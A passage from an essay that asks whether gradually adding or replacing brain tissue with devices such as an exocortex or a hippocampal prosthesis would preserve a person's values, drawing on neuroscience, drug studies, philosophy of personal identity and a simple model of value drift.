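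*Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning* compared participants whose big toes were numbed with a local anaesthetic with others given a sham treatment. Both groups learned to use the thumb, presumably because they could see what it was doing. Those who could feel their toes were better at learning to move the thumb by itself and at using it while distracted. Their brains were apparently using sensations from the feet to keep track of something attached to the hand. An exocortex would have no part its owner could watch, so the owner would have to rely entirely on the signals between it and the brain.

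### A prosthesis modelled on the hippocampus

A memory prosthesis for the hippocampus comes closer than any other existing device to imitating a brain circuit, whereas a cursor decoder and a robotic thumb don't resemble the tissue they work with. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California developed the prosthesis with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler at Wake Forest University. In the hippocampus, signals pass from a region called CA3 to another called CA1, and the pattern of pulses in CA1 helps determine whether the person forms a lasting memory. The prosthesis is meant to supply that pattern when the hippocampus fails to.

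To build the model, the researchers record neurons in both regions while the patient does a memory task. They then fit equations that predict the output of CA1 from the input it receives from CA3. For each CA1 neuron, the model computes at every moment

*w* = *s* + *a* + *ε*

where *s* is the combined effect of recent pulses from the CA3 neurons, including the way those pulses interact, *a* is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own recent pulses, and *ε* is random noise. If *w* exceeds a threshold, the model predicts a pulse. When the patient later sees a new image, a computer reads the activity in CA3, works out which pulses should follow in CA1, and sends small currents to the electrodes there in the same pattern.

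The team first tried this in rats. In 2011, they reported that after they partly blocked a rat's hippocampus with a drug, the rat could again perform a memory task when the model supplied the missing output. In 2013, they took patterns from trained rats and delivered them to rats that had never practised the task with a delay, which then did better. This result is relevant to what a prosthesis might carry from one mind to another, although the task only required the rats to remember which lever they had just pressed.

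Hampson and colleagues (2018) reported the first human trial. The patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had already placed electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation based on the patient's own model improved performance on this task by 37 per cent and on a later test of image recognition by 35 per cent. These are relative gains, measured in a small group of patients during a short hospital stay.

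More recent results are mixed. Brent Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen 14 patients' memory for particular kinds of content, such as animals or buildings. For each category, they derived one fixed pattern of stimulation from the patient's own recordings. Memory changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, improving in nearly two-thirds of those cases and worsening in the rest. Improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one in patients who already had poor memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

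This device is brain-like in a narrower sense than the exocortex proposal requires. The 2018 model reproduces the relation between a circuit's inputs and outputs, at least for the few neurons the electrodes can reach and the kind of task the researchers used to fit it. It runs as equations on a computer outside the head and has no cortex-like learning rule. The fixed patterns used in 2024 imitate the circuit even less, because they do not respond to what CA3 is doing at the time.

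The researchers also wanted to improve the circuit, so they fitted their models to the activity that accompanied successful remembering. That is reasonable for a memory prosthesis, but someone has to decide what counts as success. If a permanent version strengthened some categories of memory more than others, its owner would later make decisions using a skewed record of her own life. A device that copied her hippocampus faithfully, including its failures, would avoid this problem but be much less useful.

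### Years of use at home

The experiments described so far lasted hours, days or at most a few weeks. Evidence about longer periods comes from paralysed people who use implants at home. In 2024, Mariska Vansteensel and colleagues described a woman who had used one to communicate for seven years. She had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. She relied on the implant more as she lost control of her eye-tracking device, then less from the sixth year, and stopped using it when it became unreliable. The researchers found no technical fault. Her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain was losing tissue, so the disease had probably made the implant useless.

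Nicholas Card and colleagues (2025) reported on a man with ALS who used an implant almost daily for nearly two years, for thousands of hours, and kept a full-time job. The implant turned his attempts to speak into text at about 56 words a minute and also let him control a cursor. Nick Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined recordings from similar implants in 14 participants in the BrainGate trials, a long-running American research programme. Some participants had had their implants for more than seven years. Only about a third of the electrodes picked up usable pulses from neurons, but that share declined very little over time.

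Signals from an implant can remain useful for years even as they change. He, Siok and Wang (2026), in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, still regard long-term stability as a central challenge, because implants with needle-shaped electrodes often need frequent recalibration. To recalibrate a decoder, researchers or an automatic program refit its weights to the person's current brain activity. Users also change their neural strategies in response to the decoder's behavior, as Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Neurons to Conversation*. So even if a user's accuracy has been steady for two years, their brain and decoder may both have changed a good deal.

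This is closer to the mutual learning that Sotala and Valpola imagined than the monkey experiments were, because in those, the researchers kept the decoder fixed while the animal learned. But a speech decoder's output can be checked against the word the user was trying to say. A device involved in forming someone's preferences would have no such clear standard of correctness. If its owner's priorities drifted, perhaps because of the device, recalibration would fit the device to her new priorities and make the drift harder to notice.

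None of these teams measured values. The monkey researchers measured success and speed, the Third Thumb researchers measured skill and whether the device felt like part of the body, and the hippocampus researchers tested memory for images. People who have had implants for years would be the obvious group to ask, but ALS would make their answers hard to interpret, because it can damage the frontal lobes and perhaps half of patients develop some change in thinking or behaviour, such as apathy. A fair study would compare implant users with patients at the same stage of the disease who communicate by eye tracker. Even if the two groups had the same values, that would be only mildly reassuring about an exocortex, because the existing implants mostly read from areas that control movement and speech and send nothing back.

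## Which parts of the brain carry a person's values?

The valuation system, as neuroscientists often call it, is the set of brain regions that make one outcome matter more to someone than another. Some of these regions are in the cortex, which an exocortex would enlarge, and others lie beneath it.

### Drives, dopamine and learned values

The hypothalamus and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, generate innate drives. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, lists rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation.

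Direct evidence from people is scarcer. *The human hypothalamus coordinates switching between different survival actions* describes a 2024 study in which people had their brains scanned while they alternated between hunting prey and escaping a predator in a simulated task. Activity in the hypothalamus reflected the switches, and the hypothalamus was the only region in the relevant network whose activity was associated with better coordination afterwards.

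Innate drives also influence what the rest of the brain learns. A hungry young animal explores and feeds, and *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* argues that this experience gradually shapes the more adaptable regions, including the cortex.

Much of this learning depends on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. Many dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. The standard model of their signal is

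*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward just received, *V*(now) is the value the animal had learned to expect from its current situation, and *V*(next) is the value of the situation it enters. The number *γ*, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the brain adjusts *V*(now) by a fraction of *δ*.

Suppose a child hears an ice-cream van's tune for the first time and then gets an ice cream worth 10 units to her. If *γ* is 1 and her brain adjusts by half of *δ* each time, the tune is worth 5 after the first ice cream, 7.5 after the second, and eventually almost 10. By then the ice cream no longer surprises her, and the dopamine signal comes when she hears the tune. If the van has sold out, *δ* is about −10. Money and praise may become valuable to people in much the same way.

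The striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of the dopamine, stores many of these learned values. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, tracks the rewards and punishments that particular outcomes would bring. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, seems to help people compare very different options, such as a meal and an evening with a friend. The two cortical regions overlap, and researchers draw the border between them in different places.

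O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, think dopamine models of this kind leave out the important role of goals. In these models, an animal reacts to rewards and punishments, so its behaviour reflects the sum of its past reinforcement. But people also organise their behaviour around goals, as a student might when she spends years training for a job that no one in her family has ever done. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, O'Reilly suggests that several loops between the frontal cortex and the striatum together represent goals. One deals with outcomes that matter biologically or emotionally, another with plans, and another with the overall estimate of whether something is worth doing. If so, someone who knew all of a person's innate drives would still know rather little about her goals.

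### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes a sharper division between the innate and learned parts of the brain. In his online essay *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in 2026), he groups the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala into a "learning subsystem" that makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. He thinks these regions produce nothing useful at first and improve only through experience, like an artificial neural network that starts with random weights.

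The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of Steven Byrnes's "steering subsystem", which evolution has largely fixed. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. In his view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's work in broadly similar ways, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its steering subsystem rewards different things.

Byrnes then has to explain how innate drives come to respond to learned concepts. A teenager may dread giving a speech, but her genes can't specify which of her neurons will represent speeches. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his answer, a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's reactions. Connections that improve the prediction are kept, and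 the others weaken. If classmates have laughed at the teenager before, a Thought Assessor may have learned which patterns of activity came just before her embarrassment. Thinking about a speech would then be enough to make her uncomfortable.

Atlases of cell types in the mouse brain provide some support for the division. Chen and Macosko report that neurons are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while different areas of cortex reuse largely the same types. One would expect this if the cortex contained many copies of a general learning circuit and the deep regions contained many specialised ones. But regions that control breathing and swallowing might need varied cells whether or not they also train the cortex. Asterisk's essay, though sympathetic to Byrnes, describes the details of his theory as far from validated, and Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists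 would accept the theory.

Several lines of research suggest that the two subsystems are less separable than he proposes. *Concepts, Goals and the Control of Survival-Related Behaviors* (Barrett and Finlay, 2018) questions the assumption that behaviours such as defence and foraging each have a dedicated innate circuit. *Does Cognition Have a Role in Plasticity of "Innate Behavior"?* (Gorostiza, 2018) goes further, arguing that no behaviour is strictly innate or strictly learned, because experience can modify all behaviours to some extent and all learning depends on inborn mechanisms.

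The hypothalamus changes with experience. *Sequential Activation of Lateral Hypothalamic Neuronal Populations during Feeding* cites evidence that cells there change their responses when an animal learns that a signal predicts food, and that cells involved in aggression respond more strongly after repeated fights. Mice innately freeze or flee when a dark disc expands overhead like an approaching bird of prey. They can learn to stop doing this, and *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* found that this learning depends on the hippocampus.

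Byrnes accepts that the steering subsystem can change, but he thinks it does so by adjusting a few built-in settings. For example, one connection in a rodent's hypothalamus might in effect count the fights the animal has won and make it more aggressive as the count rises. This explains the findings about aggression fairly well. The food signals are harder to explain this way, although the learning might happen elsewhere and its results reach the hypothalamus as an input.

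If the steering subsystem has only a few settings, engineers could enlarge the cortex with an exocortex and be fairly confident that the person's drives would stay much the same. But if the cortex and hippocampus constantly retune the drives, a larger cortex might gradually change them.

### Damage to one region can change moral judgement

In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In the hard "personal" dilemmas, someone can save several people only by directly harming another person. *How does morality work in the brain?* reports that the patients were significantly more likely to endorse the utilitarian option, the one that produces the most welfare overall.

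Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues found a similar tendency in people without a lesion in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2012). They gave 50 dilemmas to 20 people with alcohol dependence, which impairs functions of the prefrontal cortex, and to 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. But heavy drinkers may differ from other people in many ways, so this is weaker evidence about a particular brain region.

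The patients may have become less averse to harming people, so their judgements don't show that they had become more concerned about saving lives. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites a finding that people with ventromedial damage sweat less than others when they consider personal dilemmas, which suggests that the thought of harming someone upsets them less. *Cold or calculating?*, a brain-imaging study, also links counterintuitive utilitarian judgements to a weaker aversion to harming. The damage may therefore have changed the patients' considered judgements by changing what moved them.

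Damage to the hippocampus seems to have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage on both sides approved of the utilitarian options less often than other people, and rejected actions that would harm even one person. They also showed more emotional arousal during the task. This is a reason to test moral judgement as well as memory in people who use a hippocampal prosthesis.

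These effects don't appear in every study. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* mentions research on brain injury that found no utilitarian shift, although the patients gave less developed reasons for their decisions. The dilemmas are also hypothetical, and a patient who approves of pushing a stranger off a bridge might never do it.

Some evidence of changes also comes from outside the laboratory. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, people with ventromedial damage can be indifferent to violations of moral rules and show little empathy for the victims. Damage to this area or its neighbours before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. This suggests that people need these regions to acquire moral values as well as to apply them.

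### Drugs that imitate dopamine

Dopamine agonists are drugs that activate dopamine receptors. Doctors prescribe them mainly for Parkinson's disease, in which many dopamine neurons die. Some patients who take them develop impulse-control disorders. *Impulse Control Disorders in the Polish Population of Patients with Parkinson's Disease* (Toś, Grażyńska et al., 2023) describes these disorders as a pressing, irresistible desire for activities such as gambling, sex, binge eating or shopping.

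*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) compared Parkinson's patients in Luxembourg who did and did not take these drugs. Impulse-control problems affected 15.4 per cent of the 253 users and 6.9 per cent of the 217 non-users. If the drugs caused the whole difference, that would be about one extra case for every twelve patients who took them. The problems also became more common among users over two years. However, doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, and the study counted even slight problems.

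Other studies report very different rates. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients in Shanghai*, found such disorders in 9 of 217 patients, or about 4 per cent. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found at least one impulse-control behaviour in about 45 per cent of patients, but its broad definition included excessive devotion to hobbies. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, give a range of 2.6 to 34.8 per cent. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more informative than any overall rate.

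Two of those comparisons strengthen the evidence that the drugs contribute to these disorders. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found the disorders in 12.7 per cent of 613 Spanish patients and 1.6 per cent of 179 people without the disease, and the risk rose with the dose of agonist. In the PRISM survey, most of the behaviours were less common among patients who had stopped agonists than among those still taking them, which suggests the effect is at least partly reversible.

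Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation either. Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, found more of these symptoms in people who took agonists for hormonal disorders. But the Spanish patients who developed problems were more likely to have had an impulsive personality or an earlier impulse-control disorder, so the drugs may partly amplify existing tendencies.

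A common explanation is that the drugs keep the brain from registering disappointments. When a gambler loses a bet, his dopamine activity normally dips and he learns to expect less from the next one. A drug that keeps the dopamine receptors active could mask the dip, so that he learns much more from his wins than from his losses. He might still believe that gambling is foolish while he empties his savings account. At least at first, the drug would have changed his motivation and behavior without changing what he endorses.

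These patients kept their own cortex and memories, but a change in one chemical signal was enough to alter what some of them pursued. A brain-like prosthesis that interfered with dopamine could plausibly do the same. Electrical stimulation of these circuits provides some more direct evidence.

### The same rewards in a larger world

An exocortex might leave all of these signals alone and only improve its owner's understanding of the world. Her goals could still change, as a toy case shows.

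Suppose a simple animal receives one unit of reward whenever its tongue detects sugar. It knows of only four places, which lie in a row, and a berry bush grows in the last one. If *γ* is 0.9, a berry is worth 1 to the animal when it stands at the bush, 0.9 one step away, 0.81 two steps away and about 0.73 at the far end. The animal therefore walks towards the bush wherever it starts.

If the animal gained a far larger model of the world but kept the same sugar detector, it could think about seeds, soil and seasons, and so plant bushes closer to home. It would pursue the same goal as before, but more effectively.

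But a larger model may also include ways to trigger the reward that the small one could not represent. The animal might discover that touching a wire to its tongue activates the sugar detector. If the bush yields one reward every four steps and the wire yields one every step, the animal may never visit the bush again. Chen and Macosko describe a similar problem in people, who have innate drives for rich food and social approval and now live with processed sugar and social media. The animal might resist the wire if it had come to care about berries for their own sake and could foresee that using the wire would lead it to abandon them. Whether it resisted would depend on what it had learned to value, because the reward signal alone would lead it to the wire.

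A goal can also lose its meaning when an agent's model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model, or "ontology". If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, its goal may no longer be well defined, which De Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now requires.

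De Blanc worked through a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. His program searched for the best match between the two models by choosing probabilities that let each one reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. It then translated the goal with the rule

*U*new(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*t* | *s*) *U*old(*t*)

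where *U* is how desirable a location is, *φ*(*t* | *s*) is the probability that new location *s* corresponds to old location *t*, and the sum runs over all the old locations. The ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one. The new second location matched the old second, the new fourth matched the old third, and the new middle location was split almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect.

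The result is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third location, the same probabilities would give a value of 1 to the new fourth location and only about 0.5 to the new third. The agent would move to the fourth, even though someone counting from the left would say it should stay in the third. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" were the same place, so the original goal doesn't determine which the agent should now prefer.

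An exocortex could put its owner in a similar position. A conservationist who has spent her career protecting a rare species of fish might see, with a much larger mind, that her "species" is several populations that blend into their neighbours. She could decide to protect the genes, the populations or the whole river, and someone with the same history and drives might choose differently.

De Blanc notes that an agent can avoid such a crisis if its goal refers only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those inputs don't change when its concepts do. But the agent may then try to manipulate the signal, as the animal does with the wire. People are vulnerable to both problems because they rely partly on reward signals and partly on goals about the world.

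### What would an enlarged cortex leave in place?

If engineers enlarged someone's cortex and left her hypothalamus, brainstem and dopamine system alone, she would keep one important source of her values. She would still get hungry, and if Chen and Macosko are right that compassion and social bonding are partly innate drives, she would probably still care about other people.

This gives some support to Sotala and Yampolskiy's view that a mind's architecture limits which values it can adopt. They note that large-scale social engineering often meets widespread resistance, even in dictatorships. If people resist partly because of their innate drives, a person who kept her drives would keep some of the same limits. Psychopaths, whose cortex is broadly like anyone else's, may have such different values partly because their drives are different, or because the connections between those drives and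 what they have learned are different. If so, "the same basic architecture" would have to include more than a shared cortical algorithm.

But those limits are wide. Monks and mercenaries have much the same innate drives, and presumably differ mostly in what they have learned. An exocortex would add to the learned part, and its effect on values would probably depend on where it was connected. Extra visual cortex might mainly help its owner recognise things. A replacement for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex would take over a region where damage alters moral judgement, so the original drives would do much less to protect the person's values.

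The connections to the striatum may matter just as much. If Byrnes is right, a thought affects someone's motivation because circuits in the striatum have learned which innate reactions tend to accompany it. Sotala and Valpola's exocortex would connect to the cortex, and they leave most other regions for later. A thought that existed only in the device could therefore reach those circuits only through the original cortex, and that route would disappear as the tissue aged and died. The person might then remember everything she used to care about but feel little desire to act on it, unless engineers also connected the device to the striatum and gave the circuits there time to learn.

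## Does adding or replacing parts slowly guarantee that values survive?

Sotala and Valpola expect a person's personality to move gradually from an ageing brain to an exocortex, and Hébert would replace the cortex one small piece at a time. The argument that going slowly is enough to protect someone's values assumes that if no single step changes them noticeably, a long series of such steps won't either. Philosophers have examined a similar argument in detail, but mostly about consciousness.

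### Replacing one neuron at a time

In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of a person's neurons with chips, each giving the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaced. He expected the person to keep talking exactly as before. In Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain, and the patient presses a button to switch between the real tissue and the simulation. Once the patient is satisfied that the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer.

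The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious if it had the same functional organisation. By this he means the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

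Suppose, contrary to what Chalmers believes, that a complete silicon copy of a person's brain has no experience. Now imagine a long series of brains between the original and the copy, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip. If experience vanished all at once somewhere in the series, replacing a single neuron would end it, which seems very unlikely. Otherwise experience would have to fade. Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, halfway along the series, who is watching a basketball game. Joe insists that the players' uniforms are bright red and complains of a throbbing headache, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a mild twinge. He reasons well but is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Joe's experience has not faded.

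John Searle, a philosopher who doubts that the right program is enough for a mind, described a different outcome, in which the patient's experience shrinks while his behaviour stays the same. When doctors hold up a red object, he wants to shout that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice report that he sees something red. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

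This exchange matters for values because Searle's patient acquires a new desire, to cry out, without any change in how his brain functions. If Chalmers is right, a person's desires can't change unless the brain's functioning changes too.

In his second argument, Chalmers supposes that a silicon copy's experience differs from the original's. Surgeons give him a silicon duplicate of one small brain circuit and a switch between the two, like the button in Moravec's story. If silicon produced blue where neurons produced red, an apple would change between red and blue as he flipped the switch, and he would not notice even if he were paying full attention. He finds this even harder to accept than Joe's case.

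Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, rejects the argument by appealing to vagueness about consciousness, and *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) also rejects it. Trying the operation on a volunteer would not settle the matter, because someone whose chips duplicated the missing neurons would report no change whether or not their experience had changed. Chalmers accepts that we know in advance what the volunteer would say, but thinks the report would still be hard to dispute.

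### What functional equivalence guarantees

The argument supports the survival of values better than the survival of consciousness, but only because its premise already contains most of the conclusion. Chalmers describes the brain in enough detail to determine how a person is disposed to behave, so a functionally equivalent brain would make the same choices, squeeze a handle just as hard for the same reward, and give the same answers to a questionnaire about values. This leaves open only whether its owner would feel anything while doing so.

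This result doesn't depend on replacing the parts slowly. If surgeons replaced a whole brain overnight with an exact functional equivalent, the patient's values would be as safe as if the replacement had taken fifty years. If they spent fifty years installing chips that were slightly wrong, the patient could well end up with different values. Chalmers makes the replacement gradual so that he can ask about the stages when only part of the brain has been replaced.

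Functional equivalence is also very demanding. Neurons change as a person learns, so a chip that copied a neuron's present responses, but not how its connections strengthen, might not stay equivalent. Neurons also respond to dopamine and hormones. A chip that didn't respond to these might pass every electrical test and still alter what its owner wanted. Chalmers allows for this by requiring the replacement to duplicate every component that matters, including the brain's non-neural cells if they play a role. He writes that his principle does not apply if the replacement fails to duplicate the brain's organisation.

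Real chips would only approximate the neurons they replaced. If some fired slightly too easily and others not quite easily enough, many of the errors might cancel out. But if all of them responded too weakly to dopamine, the errors would add up.

An extension cannot meet the premise of equivalence, because it has no original part to match. Even if every neuron in someone's brain kept exactly the same rule for turning inputs into outputs after surgeons connected an exocortex, the neurons would receive new signals, so they would produce different outputs and, over time, form different connections. An exocortex that made no such difference would serve no purpose. Even some replacements, such as the hippocampal prosthesis, are meant to improve on the original tissue, not just match it.

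So the neuron-replacement argument does not support the claim that a gradually added exocortex would preserve its owner's values. Defending that claim requires a different argument, probably that each addition changes the person only slightly and that slight changes are safe.

### Would it still be the same person?

The most developed arguments about slight changes concern survival. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits every month for 100 months. Dave seems to survive the first month. Identity is transitive, so if each month's Dave is identical to the previous month's, the Dave of month 100 is identical to the original. Chalmers finds it very plausible that Dave survives.

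One reply is that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing them all does. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and the procedure slowly kills Dave. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain is gradually replaced, so this view might imply that ordinary life slowly kills us too.

Whether Dave survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time. According to biological theories, a person survives as long as their brain or body does. Psychological theories require memories, beliefs, character and so on to continue in the right way. "Closest continuer" theories identify the person with whatever later being is most closely related to them. Other views hold that a person is a soul, or that there is no lasting self. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites,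 34 per cent favoured a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. They also considered a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a perfect duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent thought the traveller survives and 31 per cent thought the traveller dies.

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* describes a series of cases closer to a gradual change of values than Dave's is. In what he calls the Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace anywhere from none of Parfit's cells to all of them, and replacing them all produces a copy of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. Each case replaces a few more cells than the one before, so the resulting person has a little less of Parfit's body and psychology and a little more of Garbo's. The woman in the last case is clearly not Parfit, but it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could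 make the difference between his living and dying. Parfit concluded that in some of the middle cases the question "Is it me?" has no answer.

Parfit's Combined Spectrum shows that making changes in small steps doesn't guarantee that values survive. Each step is small, but the person at the end has Garbo's values. Dave keeps his values because each of his new parts is equivalent to the one it replaces, which isn't true of the new cells in Parfit's case.

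Parfit thought that psychological relations mattered more than identity, and he distinguished two. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an old intention or still caring about the same thing. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of eighty may be continuous with the girl she was at eight even if she shares few of the girl's values. Someone with an exocortex could likewise be continuous with her former self at every stage, yet keep almost none of her original concerns.

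Susan Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, thinks that someone who radically enhances their brain may not survive. She imagines a person who buys one enhancement after another, starting with an internet connection in the retina and some extra working memory, until centuries later they hardly differ from an AI. These enhancements benefit the buyer only if the buyer survives them. If an enhancement removes an essential property, something the person cannot exist without, then choosing it amounts to suicide. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider asks at what point someone who keeps adding chips, without replacing any part of their brain, is no longer the same person.

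Schneider's main target is "patternism", the view that a person is essentially the pattern of information processing in their brain. She begins with an eighteenth-century objection by Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he remembers the flogging, and as an old general he remembers being an officer but not the flogging. If sharing memories makes people identical, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must also be the boy. But the general and the boy share no memories, so by the same test they are different people. The usual reply is that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. Schneider allows that patternists might find a way to accommodate gradual change, but says they would still have to explain which changes break the chain. Losing some bad chess habits seems harmless, unlike losing all one's childhood memories. She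 is unsure about adding a memory chip for law school or a new sense such as echolocation.

Schneider's next argument uses a machine that scans an astronaut, destroys her and builds a duplicate on another planet. If the machine had failed to destroy her, the duplicate would obviously have been someone else. Schneider argues that it must therefore be someone else even when the original dies, so having the same pattern isn't enough to make it the same person. She then considers a patient whose doctor replaces 1 per cent of her neurons at each visit. The fully silicon patient seems to be in the same position as the astronaut's duplicate, but no single visit can be the one that killed her. The line between survival and death might fall at 15 per cent or at 75, and any choice seems arbitrary. TNW (2019) quotes Schneider crediting Parfit with this difficulty.

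Those who think psychological continuity is enough have several answers. A closest-continuer theorist can say the duplicate is the astronaut only when the original no longer exists. Parfit held that someone could stand in the relation that matters to two later people at once, even though she could not be identical to both. The lack of a sharp line doesn't show that patternism is false, since there is no sharp line between a heap and a few grains either. Chalmers thinks a person could survive a gradual change to a wholly different cognitive architecture if each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before.

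On Nick Bostrom's version of the view, which Schneider quotes from a document he wrote for the transhumanist movement, a person survives if certain patterns persist, including "memories, values, attitudes, and emotional dispositions", and if earlier stages of the person help to cause later ones. On this account, we would have to know whether someone's values had lasted before we could say whether she had survived, so we can't use her survival as evidence that her values lasted.

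Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, are more cautious than Schneider was in 2008. They accept that if a psychological theory of identity is true, chips that preserve memories and character might preserve the person. They also discuss narrative theories, on which people stay unified partly by telling an integrated story about their lives. A device that wrote the story for its owner could weaken this unity even while it improved her memory. Because philosophers disagree so much about identity, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They would require sellers to tell customers about this dispute, and they provisionally advise against enhancements that replace brain tissue with chips.

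They also point out that tests can't easily decide between theories of identity, because a duplicate with all of someone's memories would sincerely claim to be the original. The dispute matters less for values than one might expect, because a person and their values can each survive without the other, as with the converted banker and his duplicate.

### How small changes add up

Some simple arithmetic shows how far values could move through changes that are each almost too small to see. Suppose a person's values are an arrow whose direction represents how strongly she cares about each thing relative to the others. The correlation between two sets of values is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose also that each upgrade to her exocortex leaves a correlation of 0.99 with her values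 just before it, which corresponds to a turn of about 8.1 degrees. Each step is then

*v*(new) = 0.99 *v*(old) + 0.14 *u*

where *v* is the arrow for her values and *u* is an arrow of the same length at right angles to *v*(old).

If *u* points in a random direction each time, it is as likely to turn her back towards her original values as away from them. Its contribution to her correlation with those values therefore averages zero, and the expected correlation is multiplied by 0.99 at every step. After 100 steps it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Individual results would vary a lot. For someone with nine values, correlations from about 0.1 to 0.65 would be common.

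If every step turns her values in the same direction, the angles add up. After 11 steps her values have turned 89 degrees, and their correlation with her original values is about 0.01. After 22 steps the correlation is almost −1, so she cares most about what used to matter least to her. Comparing her values at each step only with those just before it would still have given a reassuring correlation of 0.99.

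The median person in the Dutch panel had a correlation of 0.70 with their own values twelve years earlier. If each upgrade changed a person's values in a random direction, leaving a correlation of 0.99 with her values just before it, the correlation with her original values would fall to 0.70 after about 35 upgrades, or in less than three years at one a month. Some of the change in the Dutch answers was probably noise, so her values would change as much as the panel's really did even sooner.

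In this model, going slowly also protects against random errors, but not against a consistent bias. Suppose engineers can divide an upgrade that would turn someone's values by 90 degrees into 100 steps of 0.9 degrees. If the steps go in random directions, the expected correlation at the end is about 0.99, so dividing the upgrade has removed nearly all the harm. If they all go in the same direction, the correlation at the end is still zero.

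An exocortex could easily have a consistent bias. A device that always represented some considerations better than others would push its owner in much the same direction every month, and so would an upgrade programme that kept rewarding the same kind of thinking. But the model leaves out anything that might pull her back, such as her innate drives, her friends or her habit of asking whether she is living as she should. If the pull were strong enough, the drift would stop well short of a right angle.

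Comparing each new state with the original one would limit the loss. If engineers reversed any upgrade that took the correlation with a person's original values below 0.95, it could never stay below that level, however many upgrades they tried. If each upgrade left a correlation of 0.99 with the previous state and all the changes went in the same direction, they would reverse the third. Comparison with the original is also easier than comparison between successive states. No existing questionnaire could reliably detect a change from 1 to 0.99 in one person, but a fall to 0.7 might stand out if she answered the questions many times. But a fixed standard also blocks changes that she would have welcomed after careful thought.

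### Gandhi and the murder pills

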